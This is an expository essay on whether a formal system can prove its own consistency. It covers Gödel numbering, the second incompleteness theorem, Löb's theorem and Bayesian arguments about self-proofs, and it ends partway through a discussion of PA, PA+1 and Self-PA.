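# Whether a Formal System Can Vouch for Its Own Consistency

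## Formal systems, proofs and what it means to be consistent

A formal system, or theory, is a set of axioms and inference rules precise enough that a machine can check whether a text is a proof. It is consistent if it proves no contradiction. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed that a system with a modest amount of arithmetic can express its own consistency as a sentence about numbers, but cannot prove that sentence if it is consistent. His result belongs to mathematical logic, but whether such a proof would give us reason to believe the system is consistent is a question for epistemology, the study of what justifies belief.

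People easily confuse a system that cannot prove its own consistency with one that can, but whose proof we have outside grounds to distrust. In a comment thread on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, one participant explained Gödel's result by comparing a formal system to a person who vouches for their own sanity, whom nobody should take at their word. Another participant replied that this changed the subject from the first kind of system to the second. The first participant conceded this, but maintained that we may well be able to prove the system consistent from the outside, so that only its own testimony is suspect, and that with testimony we first check whether the thinking behind it was reliable.

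"Prove", "consistent" and "outside" all have exact meanings in logic, and the disagreement is hard to judge without them.

### Proofs, contradictions and truth

A formal system has a language, which determines which strings of symbols count as formulas. Some formulas are axioms, and rules of inference specify which formulas follow from others. The list of axioms may be infinite, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, there must be an algorithm that decides whether any given formula is on it. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A theorem is the last formula in a proof. "T proves A" means that a proof of A exists in the system T, whether or not anyone has written it down. Saying that a system "claims" A means the same thing.

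A machine can check any proposed proof in finite time, but it may not be able to determine whether a given sentence has a proof. It can generate all the system's proofs one after another, and if the sentence is a theorem, its proof will eventually appear. If the sentence is not a theorem, the machine may run forever without settling the question. So a contradiction, if there is one, will appear after finitely many steps, but showing that there is none requires an argument about all proofs at once, however long the search has run.

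There is more than one way to define consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a textbook, lists three in its chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*: the system never proves both a sentence and its negation; it does not prove some fixed absurdity, such as "0 is not equal to 0"; there is at least one sentence that it does not prove. The last condition looks far too weak. In classical logic it is equivalent to the others because of explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies every sentence. The derivation takes three lines, where B is any sentence at all:

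1. A and not-A. (This is the contradiction.)
2. A or B. (The first half of line 1 gives A, and "A or B" follows from A.)
3. B. (The second half of line 1 rules out A, so line 2 leaves only B.)

This derivation works for any sentence B, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language. It proves that 2 + 2 = 4 and that 2 + 2 = 5, and if its language can express its own consistency, it proves that too. Conversely, a system is consistent if there is even one sentence it cannot prove.

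Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A system is sound if everything it proves is true of its intended subject. A reader of Cut the Knot's *Godel's Incompleteness Theorem* gave a simple example of a system that is consistent but not sound. Its only axiom is "0 = 1", and it has no rules of inference. Its single theorem is false, but the system is consistent because it does not prove the negation of "0 = 1".

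That system avoids contradiction because it doesn't calculate anything. A system that can calculate will prove the correct result of any particular sum, so it would contradict itself if it also proved a wrong one. It also cannot consistently prove that *every* number has some checkable property when a particular number, say 1,000, lacks it, because it could check 1,000 and refute itself. But it can consistently prove that *some* number has a checkable property when none does. It will refute the cases of 0, 1, 2 and so on, but none of these refutations contradicts the claim that some number has the property. A consistent theory can therefore have false theorems, which is why an introductory web page, *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, describes consistency as only a weak form of soundness.

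### Peano arithmetic

The standard example in this field is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a first-order theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. "First-order" means that its variables range over numbers, not sets of numbers. Its language has a sign for zero, a sign S for "the successor of" (so 2 is written SS0), signs for addition and multiplication, and the usual logical symbols.

Most of the axioms are things nobody would dispute, such as that zero is not the successor of anything and that different numbers have different successors. Two axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). Both are used to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, which is written S0 + S0 = SS0. Substituting S0 for x and 0 for y in the second gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0). The first gives S0 + 0 = S0, so S0 + S0 = SS0.

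The strength of PA comes from induction. For every formula φ(x) of the language there is an axiom

[φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(Sx))] → ∀x φ(x)

If 0 has a property, and the successor of any number with the property has it too, then all numbers have it. There is one such induction axiom for each formula, so there are infinitely many, but a machine can easily check whether a given string is one of them.

A formula with a free variable, one that no "for all" or "there is" governs, expresses a property of numbers. Chow, in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, gives the example

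z > S0 ∧ ∀x∀y(¬(x × y = z) ∨ x = S0 ∨ y = S0)

which holds of z when z is greater than 1 and is not the product of two numbers unless one of them is 1. In other words, z is prime. PA has no sign for "prime" and needs none. What Gödel saw is that "is provable" can go the same way.

### Turning proofs into numbers

PA is about numbers, while proofs are strings of symbols. Gödel connected the two in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*. He observed that the formulas of a system, "looked at from outside", are just finite series of signs and that it makes no difference what objects serve as the signs, so he used natural numbers.

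Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel’s Proof Works* illustrates the method with a slightly modified scheme from a 1958 book by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Each symbol gets a number: "not" is 1, the equals sign is 5, zero is 6, the opening bracket is 8 and the closing bracket is 9. The formula 0 = 0 then corresponds to the sequence 6, 5, 6. To pack the sequence into a single number, take the first three primes, raise each to the number in the matching position, and multiply:

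2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 243,000,000

Since every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the formula from the number. For example, factorising 243,000,000 gives the exponents 6, 5 and 6, which can then be looked up to find the symbols.

Facts about formulas now become facts about numbers. For example, the formula "not (0 = 0)" has the code 2¹ × 3⁸ × 5⁶ × 7⁵ × 11⁶ × 13⁹. The formula begins with "not", which corresponds to the fact that its code is divisible by 2 but not by 4. PA can state and prove this fact about the code.

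Proofs can be numbered in the same way as formulas. A proof is a sequence of formulas, and each formula now has a number, so another round of prime powers can combine those numbers into one. The codes grow very quickly. The one-line proof 0 = 0 would have the code 2 to the power 243,000,000, a number with more than 73 million digits. Nobody has to write such numbers out, but it is important that the conversion is mechanical in both directions.

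Checking a proof is mechanical too. Each step, such as confirming that a line is an axiom or follows from two earlier lines, corresponds to a calculation on codes. So there is a formula of arithmetic, Prf(x, y), that holds exactly when x is the code of a proof in T of the formula with code y. Everything else depends on two definitions that use Prf. In what follows, ⌜A⌝ denotes the numeral of the code of A.

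The provability predicate of T, Pr(y), is the formula ∃x Prf(x, y), which means that some number codes a proof in T of the formula with code y.

Con(T) is the sentence ¬Pr(⌜¬(0 = 0)⌝): "no number codes a proof in T of the formula not (0 = 0)".

In the coding above, the absurd formula has a 29-digit code, and Con(T) is the statement that no number has a certain complicated but calculable relation to that code. This statement is similar in form to the statement that a particular equation has no solution in whole numbers. Other absurdities would work equally well, and many authors use 0 = 1.

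If T proves A, then some number codes a proof of A, and T can carry out the calculation that checks it, so T also proves Pr(⌜A⌝). If T does not prove A, then Pr(⌜A⌝) is false, and T can prove for each particular number that it does not code a proof of A. It does not follow that T proves the general statement that no number does.

### Inside and outside

We reason inside T when we derive sentences using T's own axioms and rules, and outside T when we treat T as an object that generates strings and argue about which strings it generates. For example, "S0 + S0 = SS0" is a theorem inside PA, while "PA proves S0 + S0 = SS0" is a statement about PA from outside. The coding gives some outside statements a counterpart inside T, and Con(T) is the counterpart of the statement that T is consistent.

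Someone who argues about PA from outside still assumes some principles of reasoning, and a logician could write those down as another formal system, with an outside of its own. So by an outside proof of T's consistency, logicians usually mean a proof that uses at least one principle that T does not prove.

### Gödel's second theorem

Before Gödel's work, critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer rejected common ways of reasoning about infinite totalities. The German mathematician David Hilbert hoped to defend these methods by proving that they never lead to a contradiction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* recounts. The proof had to use only "finitary" reasoning about concrete strings of signs, because a proof that relied on the disputed methods would assume what the critics doubted.

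Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stands in the way. It applies to a system T under three conditions. A machine can recognise T's axioms. T contains enough arithmetic to reason about codes: PA is more than enough, and the standard proofs need roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, a much weaker system that allows induction only for formulas without "for all" and "there is". And the formula Pr behaves as a provability predicate should, in that for all sentences A and B:

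- if T proves A, then T proves Pr(⌜A⌝);
- T proves Pr(⌜A → B⌝) → (Pr(⌜A⌝) → Pr(⌜B⌝));
- T proves Pr(⌜A⌝) → Pr(⌜Pr(⌜A⌝)⌝).

The opening line is the calculation described above. The next records that a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A combine into a proof of B, and that T can prove this. The last amounts to T proving, for each A, that if A has a proof then so does the statement that it has one. The theorem then states: **if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).**

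Gödel outlined the argument in 1931. Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof, for PA, in 1939. Martin Löb put the conditions on Pr into their present form in 1955.

Without those conditions, the second theorem can fail. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined an alternative to Pr under which a sentence counts as provable if it has a proof and its negation has no proof with a smaller code. If T is consistent, no theorem has a provable negation, so the two formulas are true of the same sentences. Yet T proves the "consistency" sentence built from Rosser's formula. The second theorem therefore depends on how a formula defines provability as well as on which sentences it is true of, and one can fairly ask whether a given sentence really expresses consistency.

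The theorem rules out Hilbert's plan for any such T that includes the modest methods, because T proves whatever a part of it proves. It does not rule out every proof that T is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the theorem concerns derivability in one particular system, and that mathematicians can conclusively show that many theories are consistent. For example, Gerhard Gentzen published a consistency proof for PA in 1936, using a principle that PA does not prove.

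### Four different claims

With these terms in hand, the muddle in the comment thread comes apart into four claims about a system T:

- T is consistent.
- T proves Con(T).
- We have good reason to believe that T is consistent.
- T's proving Con(T) is such a reason.

Whether T is consistent and whether T proves Con(T) are both objective facts about strings of symbols. If T meets Gödel's conditions and is consistent, it does not prove Con(T), by the second incompleteness theorem. If T is inconsistent, it does prove Con(T), because an inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language (the principle of explosion).

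Whether people have good reason to believe that T is consistent depends on their evidence, and they can have good reason to believe it even if T is inconsistent. Gottlob Frege had what looked like good reason to trust his foundation for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it. A system could also be consistent without anybody having grounds to think so.

One can dispute whether a system's proof of its own consistency is a reason to believe the system consistent, even without knowing whether any respectable system can produce such a proof. Chow does so by imagining a plausible system that proves its own consistency and asking whether the proof should reassure anyone who had doubts. The LessWrong comparison with a person vouching for their own sanity was meant to explain why no such proof exists, but it is an argument that such a proof should not persuade us.

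## Why a system's own word for its consistency is weak evidence

Suppose someone is unsure whether a system T is consistent, and then learns that T proves Con(T). Call this a self-proof: a proof of T's consistency that uses only T's own axioms and rules. Most logicians who discuss the question think that a self-proof should not make this person any more confident. The argument runs:

1. If T is inconsistent, T proves every sentence in its language, including Con(T).
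2. A fact supports the view that T is consistent only if it is more likely when T is consistent than when T is inconsistent.
3. When T is inconsistent, a self-proof is certain to exist, and nothing is more likely than that. So its existence does not support the view that T is consistent.

A proof of a theory's consistency within the theory itself would not convince a sceptic, since an inconsistent theory would also have such a proof. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives this argument. Smith (2008), a philosopher, applies it to ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can formalise most of their work, in an answer on the website AskPhilosophers.

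Chow reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Every consistency proof assumes something, and anyone who doubts T already doubts the axioms and rules that a self-proof would use. This argument does not need explosion, the rule behind line 1. Paraconsistent logics lack that rule, so an inconsistent system built on one might not prove its own consistency. A self-proof in such a system could then be some evidence of consistency, but a reader who distrusted the system's axioms would still have no reason to accept the proof.

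### The calculation

Let the probability that T is inconsistent be 0.01 before we hear of any self-proof. If T is inconsistent, the probability of a self-proof is 1. If T is consistent, call the probability q. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that T is inconsistent, given that it has a self-proof:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × q)

Everything depends on how common self-proofs are among consistent systems of T's kind.

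| Share of consistent systems with a self-proof (q) | Probability that T is inconsistent, after learning of a self-proof |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.01 |
| Half | about 0.02 |
| One in ten | about 0.09 |
| One in a hundred | about 0.50 |
| None | 1 |

The probability of inconsistency never drops below 0.01, so even "weak evidence" overstates the value of a self-proof. At best it leaves our opinion unchanged, and at worst it shows that the system is inconsistent. The bottom row applies to PA, ZFC and every other system that meets the conditions of Gödel's second theorem, because no consistent system of that kind can prove its own consistency. Aaronson jokes in the lecture *Gödel, Turing, and Friends* that the only theories "pompous enough to prove their own consistency" are inconsistent.

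If we learned that T does *not* prove Con(T), we would know that T is consistent. But to learn this, we would have to show that some sentence has no proof in T, which is just what it means for T to be consistent.

The calculation uses only the existence of a self-proof as evidence. Someone who searches for a self-proof and finds one has slightly different evidence, because a search might miss an inconsistent system's self-proof if the shortest contradiction is very long. Suppose a search of a certain length finds a self-proof for nine in ten consistent systems of some kind, but for only half of the inconsistent ones. Finding one would then lower the probability of inconsistency from 0.01 to about 0.006. But to use this argument we would need to know these success rates, and we could not learn them from T. A reader can also follow a proof step by step and judge it as mathematics, which is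 how *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) presents a consistency proof for PA. Chow's point then applies, since the proof can be no more convincing than its assumptions.

### What is strained about these probabilities

A 0.01 chance that T is inconsistent is an odd notion, because whether T is consistent never changes. Standard probability theory also gives every logical truth a probability of 1. If T is inconsistent, a finite calculation shows it, so someone who saw all the consequences of their beliefs would already be certain of the inconsistency.

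The 0.01 can only describe someone who has not worked everything out, which is true of every actual mathematician. Mathematicians do have such doubts. In 2011 Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, announced a proof that even a fragment of primitive recursive arithmetic was inconsistent. As Chow recounts, Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes limited reasoners whose beliefs about logical facts change as they see more proofs or think longer.

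Limited reasoners, however, may not obey the rules of probability. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them daily. In the long run these probabilities obey the rules, but on a given day they may not. In the paper's example, the procedure's probabilities on day 17 do not yet reflect how "and" works for two particular sentences, A and B. It gives 0.12 to "A and B" but only 0.01 to B. The probability of A given B is found by dividing the first number by the second, which here yields 1,200 percent. The paper caps such figures at 1, but Bayes' rule assumes that they never arise.

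The value of q is even harder to defend, because formal systems aren't drawn at random from a population. There are infinitely many of them, "systems of T's kind" can mean many things, and for any particular T it is already settled whether a self-proof exists. The middle rows of the table are therefore illustrations rather than estimates. The main conclusion depends only on the fact that an inconsistent T proves Con(T), not on those rows or the figure of 0.01. We can know that fact without knowing whether T is inconsistent.

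### Why not distrust 2 + 2 = 4 as well?

An inconsistent system proves that 2 + 2 = 4, just as it proves its own consistency. If that is a reason to disregard T's proof of Con(T), it seems that we should also disregard T's proof that 2 + 2 = 4, which nobody does.

The usual reply is that we can check 2 + 2 = 4 in ways that nobody doubts, by counting pebbles or by looking at the proof, which needs only the two axioms for addition. A contradiction in T's induction axioms for some very complicated formula would not affect this proof. Smith makes the general point that we can establish that an argument is valid by examining only that argument, while to establish consistency we have to show that no argument leads to a contradiction. So we can doubt that a system is consistent without doubting each of its proofs.

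Con(T) concerns every proof in T, and so every axiom, and no check of particular proofs can cover them all.

This reply is correct about 2 + 2 = 4, but it concedes a good deal. If we believe the sum because of the pebbles, T's proof is doing no work. And there are many theorems that nobody can check with pebbles. Take the claim that the middle digit of some enormous product is even. Call it A, and suppose that we have no idea whether it is true, so that its probability is 0.5. If T is consistent and can calculate, it proves A only if A is true. If T is inconsistent, it proves A regardless. With a 0.01 chance that T is inconsistent, the probability that T proves A is

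0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.505

T proves A whenever A is true, so the probability that A is true and T proves it is 0.5. Learning that T proves A therefore raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.505, or about 0.99. The existence of a proof in T is strong evidence here, even though we have not checked the digit in any other way.

The objection therefore fails for a more basic reason than the pebbles. Our confidence in T can carry over to A because whether the digit is even has nothing to do with whether T is consistent. But Con(T) is the statement that T is consistent, so if we are 99 percent confident that T is consistent, we are already 99 percent confident in Con(T), and there is nothing to carry over.

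The objection has some force against a thorough sceptic. If we thought T had an even chance of being inconsistent, its proof of A would raise the probability of A only from 0.5 to about 0.67. Someone who seriously distrusts T should also distrust its unchecked theorems.

### A proof in a small, trusted part of T

Con(T) concerns the whole of T, but any proof uses only finitely many axioms. In the lecture slides *Computability and Incompleteness* (2025), Norrish suggests that a consistency proof for T carried out in T might still relieve our doubts about T if it needed only a small part of T.

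To see why that would help, let S be a part of T that is simple enough to trust but strong enough to check calculations, and suppose that S proves Con(T).

- If T were inconsistent, some number would code a proof in T of a contradiction.
- S could carry out the calculation that confirms this, so S would prove that Con(T) is false.
- S would then prove both Con(T) and its negation, so S would be inconsistent.

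So if S is consistent, T is consistent too. To conclude that T is consistent, we would only need to assume that S does not contradict itself, not that everything S proves is true.

Suppose, for example, that the chance that T is inconsistent is again 0.01, but the chance that S is inconsistent is only 0.0001. Setting Gödel's theorem aside for now, suppose also that when T is consistent there is an even chance that S proves Con(T). If T is inconsistent, S proves Con(T) only if S is inconsistent too. A proof in S would then cut the probability that T is inconsistent from 0.01 to about 0.0002. A self-proof that used all of T's resources could not lower that probability at all.

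Hilbert wanted this kind of reassurance, but Gödel's theorem rules it out. S is the trusted part of T, so a proof of Con(T) in S would also be a proof in T of T's own consistency. If T meets Gödel's conditions, T would then be inconsistent, and by the three steps above S would be inconsistent too.

So the exception is a good argument, but it never applies to systems of this kind. It also explains why the second theorem matters even though a self-proof would have been worthless anyway. *The Unprovability of Consistency* says the theorem matters for what it implies about proofs of *other* theories' consistency: since ZFC cannot prove Con(ZFC), nothing weaker than ZFC can either. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, similarly holds that a consistency proof in a theory we do not already believe consistent "would be useless", so it is no great loss that T lacks one. For Pudlák,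 the important point is that no theory can prove the consistency of all other consistent theories.

### Proofs that no short contradiction exists

Systems such as PA can prove something weaker about themselves. Let Con(T, n) be the statement that no proof in T of length n or less ends in a contradiction. For each particular n, this statement concerns finitely many strings, so if it is true, T has a proof of it that checks them all. But the number of strings grows exponentially with n. In binary, there are more than 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 digits, and a proof that checked them one by one would be far too long to write down.

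T has a much shorter way to show that no proof of length n ends in a contradiction. A proof of that length can contain only formulas of limited complexity. T cannot define truth for all the formulas of its language at once, but it can define truth for formulas up to a given complexity. With that definition, T can prove that the axioms that might occur in such a proof are true and that the rules preserve truth. A contradiction is not true, so no such proof ends in one. Pudlák reports that for many systems, including PA, this method gives proofs whose length is at most polynomial in n, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

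However, these proofs cannot be extremely short. Harvey Friedman showed that if T is consistent, any proof of Con(T, n) in T has length at least n^ε, for some fixed ε greater than zero. The argument adapts Gödel's, using a sentence that means "I have no proof in T of length n or less". If the sentence had such a proof, it would be false, and T could also prove it false, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, the sentence is true and any proof of it is longer than n. But T can derive the sentence from Con(T, n) in relatively little space, so a very short proof of Con(T, n) would give an impossibly short proof of the sentence.

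*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that Gödel's second theorem follows from Friedman's bound. If T proved that Con(T, n) holds for every n, it could prove each case by substituting the number. The length of these proofs would grow only with the number of digits in n. A trillion has about 40 binary digits, whereas its square root, which is the bound when ε = 1/2, is a million. For large n, the proofs would be shorter than Friedman's bound allows, whatever the value of ε.

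People disagree about whether bounded self-proofs should reassure anyone. One argument in their favour is that a bounded claim may be all we need, since nobody will ever write out a proof with 10³⁰ symbols. Chow imagines an ultrafinitist called Ulphia, who thinks statements about numbers are meaningful only when the numbers are small enough to handle. Ulphia finds no clear meaning in "PA is consistent", but she can make sense of "PA has no contradiction of length n or less" if n is feasible. If principles she accepts could prove this for an n near the limit of feasibility, she would presumably agree there is no point in looking for a contradiction.

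PA's own proof would not give Ulphia this assurance if she had doubts about PA. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes a quick procedure that outputs, for each n, a proof in T of Con(T, n). A very weak arithmetic can prove that the procedure works without assuming that T is consistent. So the procedure also works for an inconsistent T, even when n is large enough to make Con(T, n) false. Because we know in advance that the proofs exist either way, the probability of inconsistency stays at 0.01, as shown in the top row of the table.

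An unusually short proof of Con(T, n) would be evidence against T's consistency. Suppose T has a contradiction of length k. By explosion, T can derive Con(T, n) from it in a few more lines, for any n. The total length is k plus a little extra to write down n, which is below Friedman's bound once n is large enough. A proof that short would show that T is inconsistent. Some consistent systems may also have proofs of Con(T, n) that are shorter than n, but every inconsistent system has them for large enough n. Without further information, finding a proof shorter than n should therefore make us slightly more suspicious of T.

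A bounded proof in a weaker system that we already trust would be informative, for the same reason as before, and here Gödel's theorem does not forbid it, but the proof may have to be very long. Going through all the strings takes exponential space, and Pudlák conjectures that when T proves the consistency of the weaker system, the weaker system has no proofs of Con(T, n) of polynomial length. Similarly, *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) says that a strong theory has short proofs of its own bounded consistency but is conjectured to need long proofs of the bounded consistency of the next stronger theory. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) still treats Pudlák's conjecture as open, and it will be hard to prove because it implies that P is not equal to NP. If the conjecture is true, then, as Chow notes, any proof from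 the weaker system that we could show Ulphia would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

People can also come to trust bounded consistency from experience, without a proof, and the procedure in *Logical Induction* does something similar. If it works with the axioms of PA, and PA is consistent, it learns to give a probability close to 1 to the claim that PA has no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. The paper calls this result and a companion result about stronger theories "unimpressive" on their own, since an algorithm that assumed every theory consistent until someone refuted it would do as well. Unlike that algorithm, the procedure can also learn to doubt inconsistent theories before they are refuted. Given a list of them that a computer can generate efficiently, it learns to give low probability to the consistency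 of later entries long before anyone could find their contradictions by searching, although the theorem doesn't bound how long this learning takes. If PA is consistent, the probability it gives to the unbounded sentence Con(PA) settles strictly between 0 and 1.

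## What a system can prove about its own claims

A system's proof of its own consistency would not persuade anyone who doubted the system, but this does not explain why PA has no such proof. PA has other proofs that are just as unpersuasive, such as its proofs that no contradiction can be derived within it in fewer than a given number of steps. Con(PA) is different because of what PA can prove about its own proofs.

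### The derivability conditions

From here on, □A is short for Pr(⌜A⌝), the arithmetical sentence meaning that T proves A, and ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity such as "not (0 = 0)". In this notation Con(T) is ¬□⊥. Logicians call the three conditions that Gödel's second theorem places on Pr the derivability conditions:

- D1: If T proves A, then T proves □A. (If T proves something, T also proves that it does.)
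- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). (T proves that if it proves "if A then B" and also proves A, it proves B.)
- D3: T proves □A → □□A. (T proves that if it proves A, it proves that it proves A.)

PA satisfies conditions D1, D2 and D3. D1 follows from the calculation that checks a proof, and D2 from the way two proofs combine into one. D3 takes more work because it requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes as "about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering".

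D1 applies only when T proves A. It does not imply that T proves "if A, then □A" for every sentence A, which would mean that every truth has a proof.

All three conditions also hold for some formulas that have nothing to do with proof, such as "x is the code of a sentence". For that formula, Gödel's theorem implies only that a consistent T cannot prove that ⊥ is not a sentence, which is unsurprising because ⊥ is a sentence. The proof relies on the conditions, but the theorem is interesting only because Pr expresses provability.

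### How a sentence can refer to itself

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel found a general way to build one. For any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that T proves

D ↔ C(⌜D⌝)

so that D means, in effect, "I have property C".

D comes from an operation that replaces the free variable in a formula with the numeral for that formula's own code. The result is called the formula's self-application, and PA can calculate it because the operation is mechanical. The formula "the self-application of the formula with code x has property C" has a free variable, x, and D is its self-application. D therefore means that the self-application of that formula has property C, and that self-application is D itself. PA can do the calculation that confirms this, so it proves that D is equivalent to theGödel-coded statement that D has property C.

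Gödel constructed a sentence G that means "T does not prove G". If T is consistent, T does not prove G. In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that means "T proves H". H is true if T proves it and false if T does not, and neither possibility leads to an obvious contradiction. Martin Löb settled the question in 1955 by proving a more general result.

### Löb's theorem

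**If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.**

The sentence □A → A means "if T proves A, then A". Anyone who thinks T is sound will accept this sentence for every A, even a false one. For example, "if PA proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is true if PA does not prove that 0 = 1. The philosopher Graham Priest writes in Inference (2021) that all these sentences are true if the axioms are sound, but T can prove □A → A only when it can also prove A itself.

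Löb's proof closely follows Curry's paradox, which Priest illustrates with the claim that Julius Caesar was a frog. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Caesar was a frog". Suppose it is true. Then if it is true, Caesar was a frog, and we have supposed that it is true, so Caesar was a frog. We have shown that *if* the sentence is true, Caesar was a frog. This is what the sentence means, so it is true, and Caesar was a frog. The usual diagnosis is that no consistent language can apply "true" to all its own sentences in the way this argument requires. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable in T", which T can express.

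Suppose that T proves □A → A. Let L be a sentence that means "if T proves me, then A". T then proves each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → A), by the construction of L.
2. L → (□L → A), from line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → A)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □L → □(□L → A), from line 3 by D2.
5. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 4 by D2.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □A, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □A → A, by the supposition about A.
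9. □L → A, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □L, from line 10 by D1.
12. A, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 show, for any A, that if T proves L, it also proves A. The supposition comes in only at line 8, where it lets us infer A from "T proves A". Line 9 is "if T proves L, then A", which is what L means, so T has proved L. T can also prove that it has proved L, and A follows.

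Henkin asked whether T proves H, the sentence that means "T proves me." T proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H. H is therefore true, since it means that T proves it.

The theorem also makes it surprisingly hard for PA to prove that its own proofs are reliable. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Any PA proof of the seemingly modest claim "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" could be extended, by the twelve lines above, into a proof of the conjecture itself.

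### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is the absurdity ⊥. Suppose T proves Con(T), which is ¬□⊥. Since "not X" is equivalent to "if X, then an absurdity", T also proves □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem, T then proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).

Boolos (1994), in *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable*, draws the broader conclusion that if mathematics is consistent, "no claim of the form 'claim X can't be proved' can be proved". Boolos means "proved" with the whole of mathematics, but the same holds for what T can prove about its own proofs. Suppose that T proves ¬□A for some sentence A. An absurdity implies everything, so T proves ⊥ → A, and by D1 and D2 it proves □⊥ → □A. Since T proves ¬□A, it also proves ¬□⊥, which is Con(T), so T is inconsistent by the second incompleteness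 theorem.

A consistent T therefore cannot prove of any sentence that it is unprovable in T. For example, T can prove that 2 + 2 is not 5, but not that it has no proof of 2 + 2 = 5.

### The theorem inside the system

All this reasoning about T took place outside T, but very little of it requires resources that T lacks. T can prove its own version of Löb's theorem:

□(□A → A) → □A

Call this sentence B. By Löb's theorem, it is enough to show that T proves □B → B. So suppose, reasoning inside T, that □B and □(□A → A) both hold. Then:

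1. □□(□A → A), from □(□A → A) by D3.
2. □□A, from □B and line 1 by D2.
3. □A, from □(□A → A) and line 2 by D2.

This shows that T proves □B → B, so it proves B. If we again let A be ⊥, B becomes

□Con(T) → ¬Con(T)

or "if I prove that I am consistent, I am not". Turned round, it is Con(T) → ¬□Con(T), "if I am consistent, I do not prove that I am". This is Gödel's second theorem about T, and T proves it. Boolos reaches the same result in eleven lines, starting from the sentence G instead of from Löb's theorem.

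T also proves the converse of "if I prove that I am consistent, I am not", because it can carry out the argument from explosion: if T proves an absurdity, it proves everything, including Con(T). Putting the two together, T proves

□Con(T) ↔ ¬Con(T)

T can prove its own consistency exactly when T is inconsistent. In the Bayesian calculation about self-proofs, this is the case where no consistent system has such a proof, so finding one makes inconsistency certain.

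According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the formalised version of Löb's theorem first appeared as a principle about □ in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not discuss arithmetic. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that every general law about □ that PA can prove follows from D2 and the formalised Löb's theorem, together with the ordinary laws of "and", "or", "not" and "if", and a rule that allows one to put □ in front of anything already proved. A general law here is one that holds whatever arithmetical sentences we substitute for its letters.

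### Does the system know that nobody would believe it?

A participant in the LessWrong thread about vouching for one's own sanity offered an appealing interpretation of Gödel's theorem. On this view, a formal system can model itself and is self-aware enough to recognise that no one, including itself, would believe its claim to be consistent.

This is partly right. T can represent its own proofs through the coding, and it proves that if it proved its own consistency, it would be inconsistent. The phrase "the system recognises that its claim would be unbelievable" is acceptable if it is shorthand for the theorem □Con(T) → ¬Con(T).

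But the interpretation, which is meant to explain why T cannot prove its own consistency, adds a motive that the theorem does not contain. It suggests that T could prove Con(T) but doesn't because the proof would be pointless. T's theorems are whatever its axioms and rules yield, and if those yielded Con(T), they would also yield a contradiction.

A system can prove a sentence even if the proof would not persuade someone who doubts the system. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that it has no short contradiction, though these proofs give a doubter no reason to trust PA. PA also proves the "consistency" sentence built from Rosser's alternative definition of provability, although an inconsistent system would prove it too.

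The interpretation also brings in readers and what would convince them, which the derivability conditions don't mention. Most mathematicians do believe that PA is consistent.

Finally, it adds a notion of belief, which causes the most trouble. The obvious approach is to count a system's theorems as its beliefs. A system that proved its own consistency would then believe that it was consistent, but it would also believe the opposite and everything else, because it would be inconsistent. A consistent T does not believe that it has no proof of its own consistency, because no consistent T can prove a claim of unprovability such as ¬□Con(T). It proves only that if it is consistent, it has no such proof.

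### PA, PA+1 and Self-PA

Löb's theorem seems to create a puzzle for anyone who trusts PA. If PA is sound, every sentence of the form "if PA proves A, then A" is true, so adding these sentences to PA should be harmless. Yet by Löb's theorem, a system that proves all such sentences about itself proves everything.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, an essay on LessWrong, resolves the puzzle by separating three systems:

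- PA is ordinary Peano arithmetic.
- PA+1 is PA together with an axiom "if *PA* proves A, then A" for every sentence A.
- Self-PA is PA together with an axiom "if *Self-PA* proves A, then A" for every sentence A.

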